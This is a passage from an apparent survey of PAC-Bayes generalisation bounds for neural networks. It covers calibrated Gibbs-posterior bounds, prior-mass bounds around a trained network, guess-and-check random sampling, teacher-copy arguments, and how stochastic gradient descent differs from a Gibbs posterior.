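| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

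On both data sets, the networks' bounds at η = 1/8 are in the same order as their test errors at η = 8. The training errors also support the idea behind the formula. For the two-layer network on MNIST, the training error with true labels fell from 50% to 17% at η = 1/16 and to 10% at η = 1/8. On CIFAR-10, where the final test error was higher, the training error fell more slowly. With random labels, the training error at η = 8 was about 10% or less, while the bound stayed above 50%. The calibration guarantees this last result, so it is not independent evidence.

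Maurer and colleagues found the same pattern on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They tested a fully connected network and VGG-16, with calibration factors of 0.14 and 0.17.

These small factors make the numerical bounds less convincing than the rankings. If LeNet-5 made no training errors on MNIST, its bound of 3.8% would be about 37% without calibration. The method also assumes that training distorts the estimated divergence by the same factor for true and random labels. Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument for this assumption in linear regression at low temperatures, but not for general networks.

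The calibration can also fail when a network fits random labels poorly, as the convolutional network on MNIST did. With a training error of 30% on 8000 random labels, a divergence of only about 650 gives a certificate of 50%. If the actual divergence is higher, the calibration shrinks it too much, and the bound for the true labels may be too low. In every experiment, however, the calibrated bound was above the test error. For the two-layer networks, the calibration factor also varied little between ten random starts.

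On the full ten-class MNIST task, Maurer and colleagues report a bound of 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. The best comparable bound from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues was 21.7%, for a network with a test error of 5.1%. Both bounds use priors chosen without the data, unlike the much lower MNIST bound from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in the earlier comparison with test sets.

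### The prior mass around one trained network

Users normally keep a single trained network instead of drawing one from a posterior. The Gibbs posterior's guarantee does not cover a network found another way, and any single network has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. Li and Xu avoid this problem by using the prior mass of a ball around the trained network h.

Define the distance between two networks as the difference between their gaps, where a network's gap is its risk minus its training error. Let B be the ball of radius ε around h, and apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the prior restricted to B. The divergence is ln(1/π(B)), and the gap of h exceeds the average gap in B by at most ε. With the bound from Pinsker's inequality, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

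R(h) − r(h) ≤ ε + √((ln(1/π(B)) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)) for every h and every ε.

Li and Xu call their version the one-shot bound because it uses a single radius. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to 0.084 when a ball of radius 0.01 has prior mass exp(−100). They also prove a bound that combines many radii.

They also show that, for every sample and prior, the largest complexity term over all networks is at most twice the largest absolute gap. If no gap is larger than G in absolute value, any two gaps differ by at most 2G, so a ball of radius 2G contains the whole class and has prior mass 1. The bound is therefore tight for the worst network in the class, up to constants and the allowance for unlucky samples. This optimality is weaker than it may seem, because the distance itself depends on the unknown gaps. No matching lower bound is possible for an individual network, because its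 training error may happen to equal its risk even when the prior gives little mass to networks with similar gaps.

To estimate the prior mass from a trained network, Li and Xu look at the features, the outputs that each layer passes to the next. Suppose a layer receives 4096 numbers per image, but over the whole data set these vary in only 22 directions. Changing the layer's weights in any other direction has no effect on its output, so those weights can vary freely within the ball. For fully connected networks, the resulting bound on the gap is roughly

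√((1/n) Σ (d_l + d_(l−1)) k_l),

where the sum runs over layers, d_l is the width of layer l, and k_l is the effective dimension of the features entering it. This counts the directions with substantial variation, with a logarithmic weight for each. The term d_l k_l comes from the weights of the d_l units along those directions. The term d_(l−1) k_l arises because the prior cannot know in advance which directions will matter, so it has to spread its mass over all possible subspaces. In the example, if the next layer also has 4096 units, the two terms add up to about 180,000 before logarithmic factors, compared with 16.8 million weights.

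Li and Xu calculated the sum for networks of increasing size. For fully connected networks on MNIST, it fell from 64 million to 48 million as the number of parameters rose from 6 million to 115 million, while the actual generalisation gap stayed around 2% with no clear trend. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, the sum fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million and the gap from 7.5% to 5.8% as depth increased from 20 to 110 layers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension rose by a factor of more than 20 in both cases. The feature-based measure also fell during training after a brief initial phase.

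However, the bound guarantees nothing useful at these sample sizes. With 60,000 MNIST images and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, even the lowest values of the measure give square roots of about 28 and 7, while the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1. The experiments therefore support the measure only as an indicator of relative complexity. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, not residual ones.

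The measure can be calculated from the training sample only under a condition that Li and Xu have not proved. Features may vary in few directions on the training images but in many more on new ones, so the unconditional theorem includes the features' average behaviour over the whole data distribution, which is unknown. To remove this unknown term, Li and Xu assume that features on new data vary little outside the directions seen in training, and not much more than in training within those directions. The assumption must hold for all weights in the class at once, and they leave open whether ordinary regularity of the features implies it.

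### Drawing networks at random

The most direct test of a prior is to draw networks from it until one fits the training data. This method, called guess-and-check, samples exactly from the prior restricted to U, which is the zero-temperature limit of the Gibbs posterior when the loss counts mistakes. Chiang, Ni and colleagues used it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) to test whether generalisation depends on the optimiser. They found that, with small training sets, guess-and-check and a search method that does not use gradients both reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

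PAC-Bayes theory helps to explain the result. Guess-and-check needs 1/π(U) draws on average. If π(U) is one in a million, a computer can finish the search, and ln(1/π(U)) is only 13.8. With 100 training examples and δ = 0.05, the Seeger–Maurer certificate is then about 18%. By contrast, fitting 100 coin-flip labels would take at least about 10^30 draws on average. So when guess-and-check quickly fits a sample that is not too small, the fitted networks are likely to predict well.

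The same calculation shows why the experiment does not extend to large samples. If a set of networks has prior mass exp(−d), it takes about exp(d) draws to hit it once, as Li and Xu point out for their balls. Hitting the ball of mass exp(−100) would take about 10^43 draws. For 8000 examples, a certificate of 5% allows a prior mass as low as exp(−400), which corresponds to 10^174 draws. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study how to estimate the probability of sampling a trained network at random. The area formula avoids the exponential number of draws because it needs only average training errors at a series of temperatures, but an inaccurate sampler would make those averages inaccurate.

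Mathematicians can sometimes bound π(U) from below without sampling. Suppose a small network, the teacher, generates the labels, and the learner draws uniformly from all larger networks that fit them. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) studied this case with weights restricted to a finite set of values. A large network can copy the teacher in w units per layer and set to zero all connections from its other units into those. The remaining weights are free. If the large network has width W and depth D, this fixes about wWD weights, and with q possible values for each weight

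ln(1/π(U)) ≤ wWD ln q, approximately.

For W = 1000, w = 10, D = 5 and three possible values, the right-hand side is about 55,000, compared with 4.4 million if all the weights had to be exactly right. Random networks that fit the data can therefore generalise once n is much larger than 55,000, even though each has about 4 million parameters.

With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have zero prior mass. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, therefore count all networks whose weights are close enough to such a copy that the output barely changes. Small errors can grow from layer to layer, which limits how far the weights may move. For weights between −M and M and inputs with p coordinates between −X and X, the number of values q in the formula becomes an effective number with

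ln q ≤ (d + 2) ln(16MwD(pX + 2)/τ),

where d is the depth of the teacher and τ ≤ 1 is the permitted error in the output. With d = 2, M = X = 1, p = 10 and τ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 46, compared with ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in the discrete example. The total rises to about 2.3 million, before a further constant that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs. At this width, the bound gives no clear advantage over counting parameters. The advantage appears in much wider networks, because the bound grows in proportion to W and the number of parameters in proportion to W².

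Madhow and Wang also let an opponent corrupt some of the labels, and the learner must fit the corrupted labels too. If a fraction κ of the labels is wrong, they bound the error by a term of order Wκ, up to logarithms, for suitable n and a depth that grows with n. For W = 1000, this bound is trivial even if only 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

### What separates ordinary training from a Gibbs posterior

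The randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples at each step, not from added Gaussian noise, and it affects some directions in the space of weights much more than others. Harel and colleagues note that the weights may then concentrate on a surface of lower dimension, in which case their distribution has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. Another difficulty is that the stationary distribution is usually unknown when the steps are large. Harel and colleagues cite a result by Azizian and colleagues that the long-run distribution resembles a Gibbs posterior but also depends on the step size and the shape of the loss.

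Maurer and colleagues suggest that their bounds at very low temperatures may carry over to ordinary gradient training. In their experiments, gradient training had a lower test error than Langevin training for five of the six networks, and its test error was below the bound for all six. These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that the bounds carry over.

The volume hypothesis is the conjecture that networks would generalise even if guess-and-check replaced gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) tests it on matrix factorisation, in which the learner models a matrix as a product of several others. The paper proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the factors become wider, and that gradient descent is better in this setting. But it also proves that guess-and-check generalises better as depth increases.
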